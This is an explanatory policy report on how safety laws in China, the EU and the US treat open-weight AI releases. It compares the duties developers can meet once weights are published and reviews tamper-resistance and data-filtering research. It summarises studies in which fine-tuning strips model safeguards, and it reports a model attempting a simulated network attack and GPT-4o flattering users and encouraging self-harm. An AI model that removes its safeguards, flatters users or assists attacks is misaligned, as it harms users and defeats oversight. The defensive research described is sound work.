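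Advice from officials could help small firms more than money would if it shortens the wait. *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026), a news flash from GMT8 Press, reports a claim by Beijing's city government that one-on-one guidance had cut the average time from four months to two and helped 54 large models through filing. The source is weak and the city was praising its own program, but a two-month cut would save the startup spending $250,000 a month up to $500,000. The program works much like an advisory sandbox, except that the firm is legally required to finish the process.

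### New rules in 2026

The regime spread to AI services that run on phones in 2026. In July the CAC announced the first seven filings for such services, including Apple Intelligence, according to Yicai's *网信办发布7款提供手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案信息* (2026). Under the national standard, these services need a security module on the device that reviews what the model generates, keeps logs and updates its keyword list whenever the phone is online. A small app developer would have to build all this for a model whose main attraction may be that it works offline.

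In April, the CAC and four other departments issued separate rules for AI companions and other services that imitate a person (GMT8 Press, *State Internet Information Office and four other departments*, 2026). The rules require security management throughout a service's life and restrict the sharing of users' conversations with third parties. They took effect in July, and by the end of October the CAC had announced one filing for a service it described as this type. Unlike much of the filing regime, these rules address a danger to the user, so they are closer to safety rules elsewhere.

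Enforcement also became more visible. The first phase of a national campaign against AI abuses dealt with more than 14,000 products, according to *人工智能月刊* (2026), a newsletter from the law firm Merits & Tree. That is almost nine times the 1,586 filings and registrations recorded by the end of June, according to TMTPost's *国家网信办：截至6月30日，累计有988款生成式人工智能服务完成备案* (2026). The campaign covered many kinds of violation, so the comparison can't show how many products had skipped filing, but it suggests that much of the market is missing from the official lists. Any small firms that skip filing save money but risk having their products removed. In July, the government said it would speed up work on a general AI law, which could change all of these duties.

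### Open weights under a rule about services

The Chinese rules apply to services, and publishing a model's weights is not obviously a service. The national standard defines a provider as an organization or individual that offers generative AI through "interactive interfaces, programmable interfaces, etc." A downloadable file is neither kind of interface, though regulators could interpret "etc." to include it. On a plain reading, a developer can publish weights without filing, and whoever runs the model for the Chinese public must file.

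This spares a university group or volunteer team that only wants to share its work. But if self-hosted copies need a full filing, twenty startups that download the same model may each have to run their own tests. They would at least inherit whatever content training the original developer had done, which matters because the standard measures the model's raw output. A startup that chose a foreign open-weight model would probably have to do more of that training itself.

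Chinese companies became the leading developers of open-weight models under this regime, so it hasn't prevented well-funded firms from competing. DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba also offer their models as services in China and have been through filing. But they could spread the cost over many users and several versions of a model, so their success is only weak evidence that the burden is light for a startup with one product and six months of cash. The rules also don't require filing for a release aimed only at users abroad. A Chinese developer may therefore find it quicker to publish weights internationally than to open a chatbot at home, although nobody has shown that this influenced any company's decision to release weights.

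## Which safety duties can be met after weights are released

China's filing rules apply to whoever runs a model for the public. This suits the technology, because many safety measures work only on the computers running the model. Once a developer publishes weights, most of those computers belong to other people. The developer can then no longer perform some of the usual safety duties, and other duties help only if it completed them before release.

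### Seven duties compared

In the table, "lost" means the developer can no longer perform the duty for copies that other people run. Many open-weight developers, including Moonshot AI and DeepSeek, also sell access to their models, and on their own services they can perform every duty a closed developer can.

| Duty | Closed service | Open release |
|---|---|---|
| Test the model before release | Feasible | Feasible only before release, and harder because people can modify the model |
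| Filter inputs and outputs | Feasible | Lost, though the developer can publish a filter for others to use |
| Monitor use | Feasible | Lost |
| Ban users | Feasible | Lost |
| Correct a fault | Feasible | Feasible only before release; later fixes reach only those who install them |
| Withdraw the model | Feasible | Lost |
| Report incidents | Feasible | Feasible, but only for incidents the developer hears about |

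Testing takes more work for an open release. A closed developer can test the product its customers will get, with filters in place, and tighten the filters later if the tests missed something. An open-weight developer has to estimate what a skilled person could get out of the weights after changing them, and it can't correct a mistake after release. The survey *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) warns that nobody yet knows which modifications a developer needs to try. Trying all of them would take too much computing time.

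Outside testers can help if they get access early enough. In July 2026, the British and American testing centers, AISI and CAISI, examined Kimi K3 before Moonshot published its weights. CAISI reported that K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in an attack on a simulated company network, compared with 28.5 for the strongest American models. K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. TechInformed's *Open-weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack* adds that the testers had switched off the American closed models' outer safeguards, which are on in the public versions. The 28.5 figure therefore overstates what an ordinary customer could get from those models. Testing without outer safeguards is realistic for K3, since anyone with the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

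Developers can easily publish filters, and Alibaba, IBM and NVIDIA have all released filter models alongside their open-weight models. These help companies that want to run a model responsibly, but anyone else can easily leave them out.

Developers monitor and ban users through their accounts, but someone running a downloaded model doesn't need one. A developer can prohibit certain uses in its license, but *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) points out that such terms are hard to enforce. Meta's license prohibited military use, yet Chinese military researchers allegedly used its models.

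A developer can replace a faulty model for every user only if the model is closed. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored the previous version. OpenAI could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model that people were downloading more than 3 million times a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. It could publish a corrected version and take down the old one, but existing copies would keep working.

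Open-weight developers can still report incidents after release, but less fully, because they rely on what they learn from the news, researchers or their own services. In New York and Illinois, the reporting deadline runs from when a developer has good reason to believe an incident occurred, so a developer that sees little of how people use its model will have little to report. This lowers the cost of compliance but also gives officials less information.

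### Expensive duties and impossible ones

If a duty is merely expensive, money can solve the problem. If startup S, with $3 million in revenue, can't afford an outside evaluation, a grant could cover it, or a government could run the tests itself.

Incumbent L couldn't monitor every copy of a published model even if it spent its entire revenue trying, because it can't see what strangers do on their own computers. A reduced fee or a place in a regulatory sandbox wouldn't help either firm, and an exemption for small developers would still leave L with a duty it can't perform. L could comply only by keeping the weights private. The university that wanted to study the model and the startup that wanted to adapt it would then have to do without them. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting open releases from such duties or by placing the duties on whoever runs the model.

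An open-weight developer may pay less for safety than a closed one because it needs no staff to monitor accounts on other people's servers and can stop guarding weights it has published. Part of the saving comes from shifting costs to others.

### Building protection into the weights

Developers can't control copies of a model after releasing its weights, but they can try to build safeguards into the model beforehand. Ordinary safety training teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the knowledge needed to answer them stays in the weights. Tamper-resistant training aims to make safeguards survive later changes to the model. Casper and colleagues say that enough further training can undo any safeguard, so the realistic goal is to make this slow and expensive enough to deter people.

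In one family of methods, the model practices against tampering. A program simulates an attempt to remove the safeguard, measures how harmful the altered model would be, and adjusts the original weights so that the next attempt works less well. In simplified form, training looks for the weights w that minimize

E(w) + λH(T(w))

where E(w) is the model's error on ordinary tasks, T(w) the weights after the simulated tampering, H the harmfulness of the altered model's answers, and λ a number that sets how much safety counts. Another method, circuit breaking, scrambles the model's internal processing of dangerous topics so that it can't give a coherent answer about them.

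Training a model against simulated tampering adds to the computing bill because each simulated attempt is a small training run. It can also make the model worse at ordinary work, since a high λ favors weights that resist tampering even if they perform less well otherwise. The same biology that helps someone modify a virus also helps a student pass an exam, so it is difficult to suppress one use without damaging the other.

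Researchers used to test defenses too differently for their results to be compared. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models, five of them versions of a Llama model with a published defense. They tried nine kinds of tampering on each model, searching through 40 settings for each kind. An automatic grader scored the model's answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1, giving high scores to specific and convincing answers. An attempt counted only if the model kept at least 90% of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a broad exam of knowledge and reasoning. Without that condition, the test would count attempts that made a model comply with every request but damaged it too much to give useful answers.

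Every model, including the five with defenses, had a worst score above 0.74. One defense, TAR, lowered the worst score by 0.12, but it had cut the model's exam result from about 45% to 18% before anyone tampered with it. About 8 points of that drop came from answers in the wrong format and the other 19 from wrong answers. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defenses themselves to each of three models, and none withstood full-strength tampering. A carefully tuned defense did reduce one model's score from 0.56 to 0.07 against a much weaker attempt, so this kind of training may at least stop casual tampering.

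Most of the models had 8 billion weights or fewer, though early tests on models with 32 and 70 billion gave similar results. The study also covers only defenses that train a model to refuse. Still, it fits the wider record, in which outside researchers have repeatedly undone published protections at little cost. According to Casper and colleagues, papers on new defenses often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but the best result that independent testers have confirmed is several hundred training steps. (A step can include many examples, so the gap is smaller than it looks.)

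Casper and colleagues also checked what developers reported about the most downloaded 2025 model family from each of ten leading organizations. None reported tamper-resistant training, and only OpenAI reported testing its model, gpt-oss, against tampering. Some developers may do this work without publishing it. But the researchers also find that private companies have little incentive to develop such safeguards, because the research is risky and any protection it produces will be partial.

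### Keeping dangerous material out of the training data

The most promising alternative is to filter the training data to try to keep a model from learning something in the first place, since a tamperer can't bring back knowledge the model never had. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a study from EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and Oxford, tested this idea by training several models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on 550 billion tokens, using either the full data or a filtered version.

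The filter had two stages. A program first searched each document for terms linked to biological threats, such as "pathogen". A small language model then selected which of the documents containing several of these terms to remove. The strictest version skipped the second stage and removed every flagged document, or 8.42% of the main training set.

The filtered models did no better than random guessing on one form of a test about biological threats, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities. The models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of relevant text, more than ten times as much as earlier defenses had withstood. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia articles did not restore the knowledge either, although it quickly undid circuit breaking.

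O'Brien and colleagues estimate that the second stage used 0.83% as many operations as training the model, but filtering took a larger share of chip time. The filter ran for about a day and a half on 80 chips, which would cost $5,760 at $2 per chip-hour. Training one of these models would cost roughly $32,000 on the chip rental assumptions used earlier, so filtering would add about 18%. The share is smaller for larger models, because the cost of filtering depends only on the amount of text, while the cost of training also depends on the number of weights. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama example, which used 15 trillion tokens, the same filter would cost about $157,000, or less than 2% of the $9 million in chip rental. These figures exclude the cost of the specialists who decide what counts as dangerous.

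The main weakness is that a filtered model can still use dangerous information that someone gives it, for example in a scientific paper or through a search tool. Adding circuit breaking helped, but no defense in the study withstood a combination of attacks. The test also used harmless facts in place of dangerous ones, so it didn't measure whether a model could help make a weapon.

In 2025, O'Brien and colleagues thought that a model with a search tool would give an attacker limited extra help, since the attacker could use the same tool without the model. O'Brien (2026) no longer finds this convincing, because newer models greatly help even people who already know a subject, as O'Brien has found with programming. O'Brien now worries that the 2025 paper made filtering look too good, and considers filtering insufficient on its own for open-weight models.

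Casper and colleagues conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little about general tendencies such as toxic language. One attempt to use it on gpt-oss was ineffective. Removing whole documents can also discard useful text along with the dangerous text, a problem that *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) tries to solve by filtering individual tokens. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) cites experiments by Rathi and Radford in which filtering reduced the unwanted ability more in larger models, though the largest had only 1.8 billion weights.

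Hacking is an especially difficult case because attackers and defenders need many of the same skills. Moonshot removed hacking-related material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced in October 2026 and planned to publish by November 4. On the company's own test of finding and exploiting software flaws, the model scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026). It still did better than its predecessor, so filtering slowed the growth of its hacking ability but did not stop it.

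Developers may get more protection by combining data filtering with other measures during training. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered medical text out of the training data and also trained the model to be bad at predicting such text. A model with a billion weights then needed over 20 times as much further training to regain the knowledge as one trained with filtering alone. Nobody knows yet whether this would work as well in a model a thousand times larger.

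Developers have to filter training data before or during the original training, so a startup or university lab that adapts a released model can't do it. Cleaning its own fine-tuning data won't remove what the model has already learned, so it can only choose a base model whose developer filtered the original data. A developer that discovers a gap in its filter after training may have to retrain from scratch, which for a model like DeepSeek-V3 would mean repeating a $5.6 million run.

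### The framework from Concordia AI and Z.ai

If safeguards can't be relied on after release, the decision to release matters more. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) sets out how a developer should make that decision. Concordia AI, an AI safety organization, wrote the framework with Z.ai, the developer of the GLM models, and they published it in November 2026.

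The framework's central recommendation is to use more cautious triggers for testing before release, and to treat an open-weight model as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one. This is because the developer of a closed model can still rely on monitoring and bans if its tests miss something. In an invented example, a developer that scores hacking ability from 0 to 100 might start its most demanding tests at 70 for a closed model and at 55 for an open-weight one. The framework doesn't specify how large the difference should be.

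The tests should also measure what a well-equipped group could achieve by modifying the model. Tse and colleagues note that a professional team can remove a safeguard once and publish the result, so ordinary users don't need the skill to do it themselves. A defense that stops only casual tampering, like the tuned one in TamperBench, therefore protects less than its score suggests.

The framework then sorts models into three zones. Developers can publish the weights of a green model after basic safety work. They should restrict a yellow model's release or release it gradually, and they should not publish a red model until they have reduced the risk. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 gradually in August 2026. Selected security partners tested it first, then customers got access through Z.ai's service, and finally Z.ai published the weights.

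A gradual release costs some developers more than others. Z.ai already sells access to its models, so it can earn money before it releases the weights. A volunteer group with no such service would have to pay for servers and for someone to vet the testers. The framework reduces this burden by calling for only simplified evaluation and self-governance when a model is well below the frontier, as most academic and volunteer models would be.

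The framework is voluntary, and one of its two publishers will use it to assess its own products. It also leaves much to judgment, because the acceptable level of danger depends partly on how well a society can defend itself. Still, a leading open-weight developer accepts that the same ability is more dangerous in a model anyone can download.

### Work that passes to the deployer

A startup that pays for a closed model usually gets some filters with it. *A Different Approach to AI Safety* (François, Péran and colleagues, 2025) reports that companies building on open models have to assemble their own protection. The available tools overlap and often don't work together, which makes development slower and more expensive. Tse and colleagues expect identity checks and monitoring to move to the companies that run open models and the websites that distribute them.

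This can make safety more expensive in total. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that filters and monitoring cost each deployer $60,000 a year, which is 2% of startup S's revenue. If 200 companies run the same open model, together they spend $12 million. A closed developer with the same 200 customers might do the work once for $2 million, or $10,000 per customer. Free filter models reduce the deployers' bill, and a startup can also pay a hosting company that provides filters. The work may also be simpler for a narrow product, such as a tool for radiologists that can reject every question that isn't about radiology.

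The startup with the radiology tool should also test its model again after fine-tuning, because Hossain and colleagues confirmed that fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's refusals. Protection from filtering the training data is more likely to survive fine-tuning than refusals are, so an original developer that spends money on filtering before release can save many deployers some work.

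None of this covers a deployer who wants to misuse the model. In that case nobody takes over the developer's duties. The victims bear the harm, and others have to pay to strengthen their defenses.

### Closed failures and open defenses

Defenders of open weights reply that closed safeguards fail as well. Users have found prompts that get around the refusals of both kinds of model, and Tse and colleagues note that customers who fine-tune a closed model through its developer's service can sometimes override its safeguards. A duty marked "feasible" in the table may therefore still fail in practice. But closed developers have the advantage that they can still respond to failures they notice, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.

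The other reply is that openness itself improves safety. Researchers can examine a downloaded model's internal workings, check its developer's claims and look for flaws without asking permission. Hospitals can run a model without sending patient records to another company. Moonshot argues that open weights let more organizations find weaknesses in their own software, including old programs that get little attention. François and colleagues cite a similar judgment from the American cybersecurity agency CISA, which said that most security experts think open security tools help defenders more than attackers, who will often get hold of them anyway.

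The comparison with traditional security tools is reasonable but incomplete, because those tools need a skilled user, while a capable model can supply much of the skill. Defenders also benefit only if they act in time. A software company may use an open model to find a flaw within days, but a small hospital may take months to install the fix.

The risk a release adds depends on what people can already get. Tse and colleagues recommend comparing each new model with existing tools, both open and closed. By that standard, a university that publishes a model well behind the best open ones adds very little risk, even though it can't monitor or recall copies. A company that publishes the most capable model yet adds much more. But Tse and colleagues warn that many small increases can add up, so developers also need to look back over a series of releases.

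## How laws treat open-weight releases

A developer can test a model before publishing its weights but can't supervise how people use the copies afterwards. Some laws excuse open releases from part of the paperwork, while others treat them much like closed models. A few proposals would hold the developer responsible for what other people do with the copies.

### The EU's exemption for open models

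The EU AI Act reduces the duties of a developer that publishes a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license, unless the model poses systemic risk:

| Duty | Closed model | Open model | Open model with systemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical documentation for the authorities | Yes | No | Yes |
| Documentation for companies that build on the model | Yes | No | Yes |
| A representative in the EU, if the developer is based elsewhere | Yes | No | Yes |
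| Copyright policy | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Public summary of the training content | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Risk assessment, mitigation and incident reports | Only with systemic risk | No | Yes |

Under the EU AI Act, a model counts as open if its license lets anyone access, use, modify and distribute it, and if the developer publishes the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. The developer doesn't have to publish the training data. Open developers must still produce a copyright policy and a summary of the training data because, according to the act's preamble, published weights reveal little about the data or how the developer respected copyright. The summary should cost little for a volunteer group that already publishes its data, but it may be the most expensive requirement for a startup that kept poor records of what it collected.

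Many models that people call open don't qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemptions. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines rule out licenses that restrict a model to research or non-commercial use, or that require separate permission above a certain number of users. Meta's license for Llama 3.1 requires companies with more than 700 million monthly users to request a separate license. Meta would therefore not be exempt for the 70-billion-parameter version, even though almost anyone can download it and it is below the compute threshold for systemic risk.

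Under the preamble, a component also doesn't qualify for the open-source exemption if a company sells it or otherwise earns money from it, for example through paid support. Posting a model in a public repository doesn't count as earning money. But a startup that plans to give its weights away and charge for support may need to pay a lawyer to find out whether the exemption applies, and the fee would offset some of the saving.

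The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, because releasing a model openly doesn't make it less dangerous. The act's preamble adds that the required measures may be harder to take once a developer has published the weights. Developers must therefore notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model meets, or will meet, the compute threshold, so that officials can know about it before release.

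This means that an open-weight developer's duties increase sharply once a model crosses the threshold. DeepSeek's V4-Pro probably used slightly more than 10^25 operations in total, so DeepSeek would have to meet all of the duties in the table instead of two. Some of these duties depend on control that a developer gives up by releasing the weights. According to Özcan and colleagues, the Code of Practice accounts for the difficulty of monitoring a model after an open release by steering developers toward safeguards before release, clear documentation and warnings to downstream users. The main expense is therefore testing and preparation, which a developer has to pay for before anyone uses the model.

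An AI system released under a free license is generally outside the act unless someone puts it on the market as a high-risk system. A volunteer group that offers a free CV screener could therefore face the same product duties as a company that sells one.

### When a modifier becomes the provider

Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies a model becomes a provider if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses far less. A startup that fine-tunes DeepSeek-V3 on a billion tokens uses about 2.2 × 10^20 operations, less than a hundredth of a percent of the 3.3 × 10^24 used to train the original model. To reach a third, it would need almost 5 trillion tokens and about $1.5 million in chip rental at the prices used earlier.

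A developer whose modification crosses the threshold has to document only that modification, such as the new training data. If the developer publishes the modified model under a free license, they can also use the open-source exemption.

The rule is stricter when nobody outside the original developer knows or can estimate how much compute the original model took. The guidelines then use a third of the relevant EU threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is 3.3 × 10^22 operations, or about $46,000 in chip rental. A developer that keeps its compute secret can therefore subject the small firms that adapt its model to the stricter rule.

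The one-third rule keeps nearly every startup that fine-tunes a model from becoming a provider, but it measures the compute used for a change, not the danger the change creates. Removing a model's safeguards takes very little compute, so someone who removes them would normally not become a provider. The original developer of a systemic-risk model has to anticipate such changes in its own risk assessment.

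### SB 1047 and the shutdown duty

The shutdown duty in California's SB 1047 would have covered the original model and its derivatives, including exact copies, fine-tuned versions and copies combined with other software. Early versions of the bill didn't clearly limit the duty to copies the developer controlled, and an open-weight developer can't switch off a model on a stranger's computer. CSIS calls the shutdown duty one of the bill's most controversial provisions and says it went well beyond anything European negotiators considered for the AI Act.

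The Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued in August 2024 that the shutdown duty would make programmers reluctant to build on open models, for fear that the models would be shut down. Li and other critics also objected to holding the original developer responsible for others' misuse of a modified model.

By the time the bill reached Governor Newsom, legislators had limited the shutdown duty to models and derivatives under the developer's control. For an open release, the duty covered only the developer's servers, so it would have cost little. But the bill still required the developer to take reasonable care that derivatives didn't pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. It also barred the developer from releasing a model that posed such a risk.

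The original developer would have kept this responsibility until someone else's fine-tuning reached the bill's compute threshold for fine-tuning, which would cost about $42 million at the chip prices used earlier. So another company could have spent $40 million fine-tuning an open model without becoming responsible for it as the developer. For a violation that caused harm, the original developer would have faced a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or about $14 million for a run of 10^26 operations. For later violations, the maximum would have been 30%.

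Defenders of SB 1047 replied that reasonable care is an ordinary standard in negligence law, and that a company that ignores an obvious danger can already be sued. That is a good answer to the claim that the bill banned open models, but a developer still has to judge, before release, what care a court will later consider reasonable for a model that anyone can retrain.

The shutdown duty didn't return after Newsom's veto. CSIS found it in none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York.

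### Open releases under the three state laws

SB 53 has no exemption for open weights. It defines deploying a model as making it available to others for purposes such as use, modification or copying, so publishing weights counts as deployment. The usual report is therefore due by the time a frontier developer releases the weights. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 follow the same basic design.

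None of the three laws requires a developer to recall copies or monitor other people's computers. They also don't forbid a release, even if the developer's tests show serious dangers. The developer has to follow its own safety framework, which can allow an open release.

An open-weight developer could also get into trouble over its framework, because a large developer can be fined for breaking its own. If it copies a closed competitor's framework, it might promise to watch for misuse and suspend offending accounts, which it could do on its own service but not for downloaded copies. In Illinois, an outside auditor would also check compliance. An open-weight developer therefore needs to base its framework on what it can do before release, which takes more thought than copying a template but needn't cost much more.

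For now, few open-weight developers have to do any of this, because even their largest models are probably below the American compute threshold.

### The SAFE AI Act draft

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released a draft of a stricter federal bill, the Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence (SAFE AI) Act, on December 2, 2026, according to Targeted News Service. The bill would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies used or released them, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block the release of any that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

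The draft SAFE AI Act, as Hashim and colleagues describe it, would let the government stop a model's release but would not require it to approve each one. Critics say the draft would require developers to get permission to publish a model. In legal form, that better describes a rival bill, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, which would create a licensing system requiring approval for every covered model before release.

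The critics are right that the power could work much like a permission requirement for the most capable open models. Nobody can recall published copies, so officials who were worried about a model would have to act before publication, and a cautious developer would wait to learn whether they objected. As with China's filings, that wait could be expensive for a startup without other income.

The critics also claim that developers would be liable for altered versions of their models. Hashim and colleagues report that the draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties, such as when an AI agent breaks into another company's computers while doing something else. It is unclear from this description whether a model still counts as the developer's after someone else has retrained it. If it does, an open-weight developer could be liable for accidents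 caused by a version it has never seen. But if someone deliberately retrained the model to attack hospitals, the attacks would be intended, at least by that person, and might fall outside the clause.

In their main public statements, the sponsors don't specifically address open weights. In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026), released two weeks before the draft, Jacobs describes the emergency power as "targeted" and meant for models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". Maloy says companies should show they have "done their homework" before their systems are widely used. Beyer says the sponsors are still seeking advice on the text. These statements suggest that the sponsors don't intend to require routine approval of every release, but only the final wording can protect an open-weight developer.

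Most of the measures would start 18 months after enactment, but the emergency power would apply almost immediately. The draft would also let states adopt stronger rules, so a developer could face state duties on top of the federal ones. Representative Lori Trahan's revised version of the FRONTIER Act would also allow stronger state laws, which the earlier version would have overridden, and it would let the government block dangerous models.

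### Liability for other people's versions

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has a model bill that is much clearer about altered versions. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026) would make anyone who releases the weights of a frontier model strictly liable for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm, including harm from derivative models. Strict liability means that victims don't have to prove the developer was careless. The bill defines catastrophic harm as at least 100 deaths, 500 serious injuries, $1 billion in property damage or a significant disruption of critical infrastructure.

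The bill covers only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and it exempts universities, deployers and companies that supply tools. It would also cancel contracts that make a small customer pay for a frontier developer's liability. Most startups would therefore be better protected than they are now.

Under strict liability, a frontier developer that publishes weights would bear a large and uncertain cost. If it estimates a 1 in 1,000 chance that some version of its model will cause $5 billion in damage within five years, its expected cost is only $5 million. But insurers may be unwilling to cover the full $5 billion, and a company worth $2 billion couldn't pay it. The developer would also struggle to argue that tampering was unforeseeable, since researchers have removed the safeguards from many models. A closed developer would also be strictly liable, but it could lower its risk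 by monitoring users and correcting faults.

The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* proposes a safe harbor for open weights. A safe harbor usually protects a company from liability if it meets certain conditions. This one would make a release much cheaper to insure, but victims would bear more of the cost of an accident.

### An age law written for central providers

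The same conflict has arisen over ordinary software. California's Digital Age Assurance Act, passed in 2025, requires operating system providers to ask for a user's age or birth date during account setup and then make an age range available to apps. *Supporting Openness & Safety* (Slater, 2026) points out that this makes sense for Windows or Apple's iOS, where one company runs the account system. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system, come from volunteers or small nonprofits and may have no central accounts.

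The law also seemed to make people who had contributed code responsible for complying with it. A volunteer who had written part of a file manager might have had to worry about age checks. Open-source groups warned that small projects might stop serving users in the state.

California's legislators responded with a second bill, AB 1856, which applies the duty only to complete consumer operating systems and apps, not to components. Its definition of "operating system provider" also excludes anyone who distributes the software under terms that let recipients copy, redistribute and modify it. Colorado took a similar approach in its own law.

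The exemption leaves a volunteer project with almost no compliance costs, but it depends on the license, not on whether the distributor can comply. A large company that gives its operating system away under a free license and also runs user accounts appears to be exempt, though it could easily ask for a birth date. The exemption probably weakens the law only slightly, since most families use systems from a few big companies.

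Slater also concludes that open-source developers got the law changed because people with technical and legal expertise spent time on it. Following legislation is another fixed cost. A large company has staff for this, while a volunteer project has to find someone willing to read bills from many states. For open-weight AI, large companies share some of the work. Nvidia, Microsoft and more than 250 other organizations signed a letter in summer 2026 asking for targeted measures instead of sweeping restrictions.

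### A lighter tier for open-source stewards

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security rules for software and connected devices, mostly exempts open-source software supplied outside any commercial activity. Companies that sell products have the full set of duties, including checking the open-source components they build in. A middle category, called open-source software stewards, covers organizations such as foundations that give lasting support to open-source software meant for commercial use.

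A steward must have a cybersecurity policy, cooperate with the authorities, and report actively exploited flaws and serious incidents to the extent it is involved. It can't be fined for breaking the act. A small foundation can probably meet these duties with part of one person's time.

A similar tier for AI could require a nonprofit that maintains an open model to publish what it knows about the model's dangers, receive reports of flaws and pass them on. Companies that sold products built on the model would do the expensive testing. This would work well for a medical chatbot, which an identifiable company sells, but it would do much less about a person who downloads a model to write malware, because there is no product or seller to inspect.

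### Duties that follow knowledge and control

Slater argues from these cases that the law should base an organization's duties on what it actually knows and controls, and that developers shouldn't have to supervise everything other people do with their work. Slater doesn't want open projects exempted entirely from regulation. Under this principle, a Linux volunteer and Apple should have different duties.

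The main objection is that a developer could escape its duties by giving up control. Suppose an incumbent monitors its closed model for misuse, as the law requires. If it publishes the weights, it can no longer monitor the copies, so on a literal reading of the principle it no longer has to, and it saves money by making the model harder to supervise.

The reply is that L controls the decision to publish. Before release, L can test the model, filter its training data, delay publication or keep the weights private. A law can attach duties to the decision to publish and make them stricter when it is irreversible, as the EU does for models with systemic risk. The principle then excuses L from monitoring strangers' computers after release, but L must still consider beforehand what those strangers might do.

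Rules that depend on what a developer knew have a similar problem, since a developer that never tests its model can truthfully say that it knew of no danger. In negligence cases, courts often avoid this by asking what a careful person would have known, and a statute can require a minimum set of tests. Either way, developers again face a fixed cost for testing, which the law could reduce for university groups by requiring less testing of models well behind the frontier.

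Also, few companies are likely to publish weights just to save on compliance. A developer that earns $10 billion a year from selling access and spends $50 million on safety rules would risk far more revenue by publishing its weights than it could save. The temptation is stronger for a company that earns its money elsewhere, such as from advertising, and gives its models away for strategic reasons. There is no good evidence that any developer has published weights to avoid a safety law.

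Duties that apply at release can't address a danger that nobody could reasonably have found by then. For example, a new technique might double a model's hacking ability a year after publication, when no one controls the copies. Under Slater's principle, the developer would owe little beyond a warning. The Future of Life Institute's bill would make the developer liable only if the harm had been reasonably foreseeable. Under either rule, the victims would probably bear most of the loss.

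## Open-weight, small and academic developers are different groups

Open-weight developers, startups and universities face different problems under safety laws, though opponents of these laws often speak as if they shared one. A startup with a closed model can monitor its users but may not be able to afford a compliance team. Meta can afford one, but it can't monitor the copies of its Llama models that other people run. A university may have both problems, or neither if it never publishes its model. An exemption written for one of these groups can therefore miss the others, or cover a company it wasn't meant to help.

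### Size and openness

| | Open weights | Closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Large** | Alibaba's Qwen (parent's revenue over $130 billion a year); Meta's Llama (over $160 billion); Google's Gemma (parent Alphabet, over $350 billion); Nvidia's Nemotron (over $130 billion); DeepSeek (backer: the hedge fund High-Flyer) | OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude (each company earns billions of dollars a year); Google's Gemini |
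| **Small** | OLMo, from the nonprofit Ai2 (leads a $152 million project for the National Science Foundation and Nvidia); EleutherAI (nonprofit); Nous Research (startup, raised $50 million in 2025) | Inception (startup, raised $50 million in 2025); Safe Superintelligence (no product, raised about $3 billion by 2025) |

The table's categories fit models better than companies, because some companies release both open and closed models. Google appears in both columns, and OpenAI has published the weights of gpt-oss while keeping its best models closed. Black Forest Labs, a German startup that makes image generators, publishes the weights of some models and sells access to others. Slater describes openness as a spectrum.

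Developer size is not a simple category either. Safe Superintelligence has few staff and no sales, so a revenue test groups it with volunteer teams, even though it has the money to hire a law firm.

### Who makes the popular open models

Large companies make most of the open models that people use. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 language models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. By March 2026, people had downloaded them 2.04 billion times. Alibaba's Qwen models accounted for 942.1 million of those downloads and Meta's Llama models for 476 million, so two very rich companies had about 70% of the total. Models from Ai2, a nonprofit, had 14.8 million downloads between August 2025 and late March 2026, a tenth of what Qwen had in February alone.

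The gap seems to have grown since then. Rai (2026), in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*, reports more than 3 billion Qwen downloads in the six months to August, compared with 418 million for Google and 227 million for Meta in 2026. The Qwen total implies about 500 million downloads a month, while Lambert and Brand recorded 153.6 million in February, so it is probably based on a broader count than theirs.

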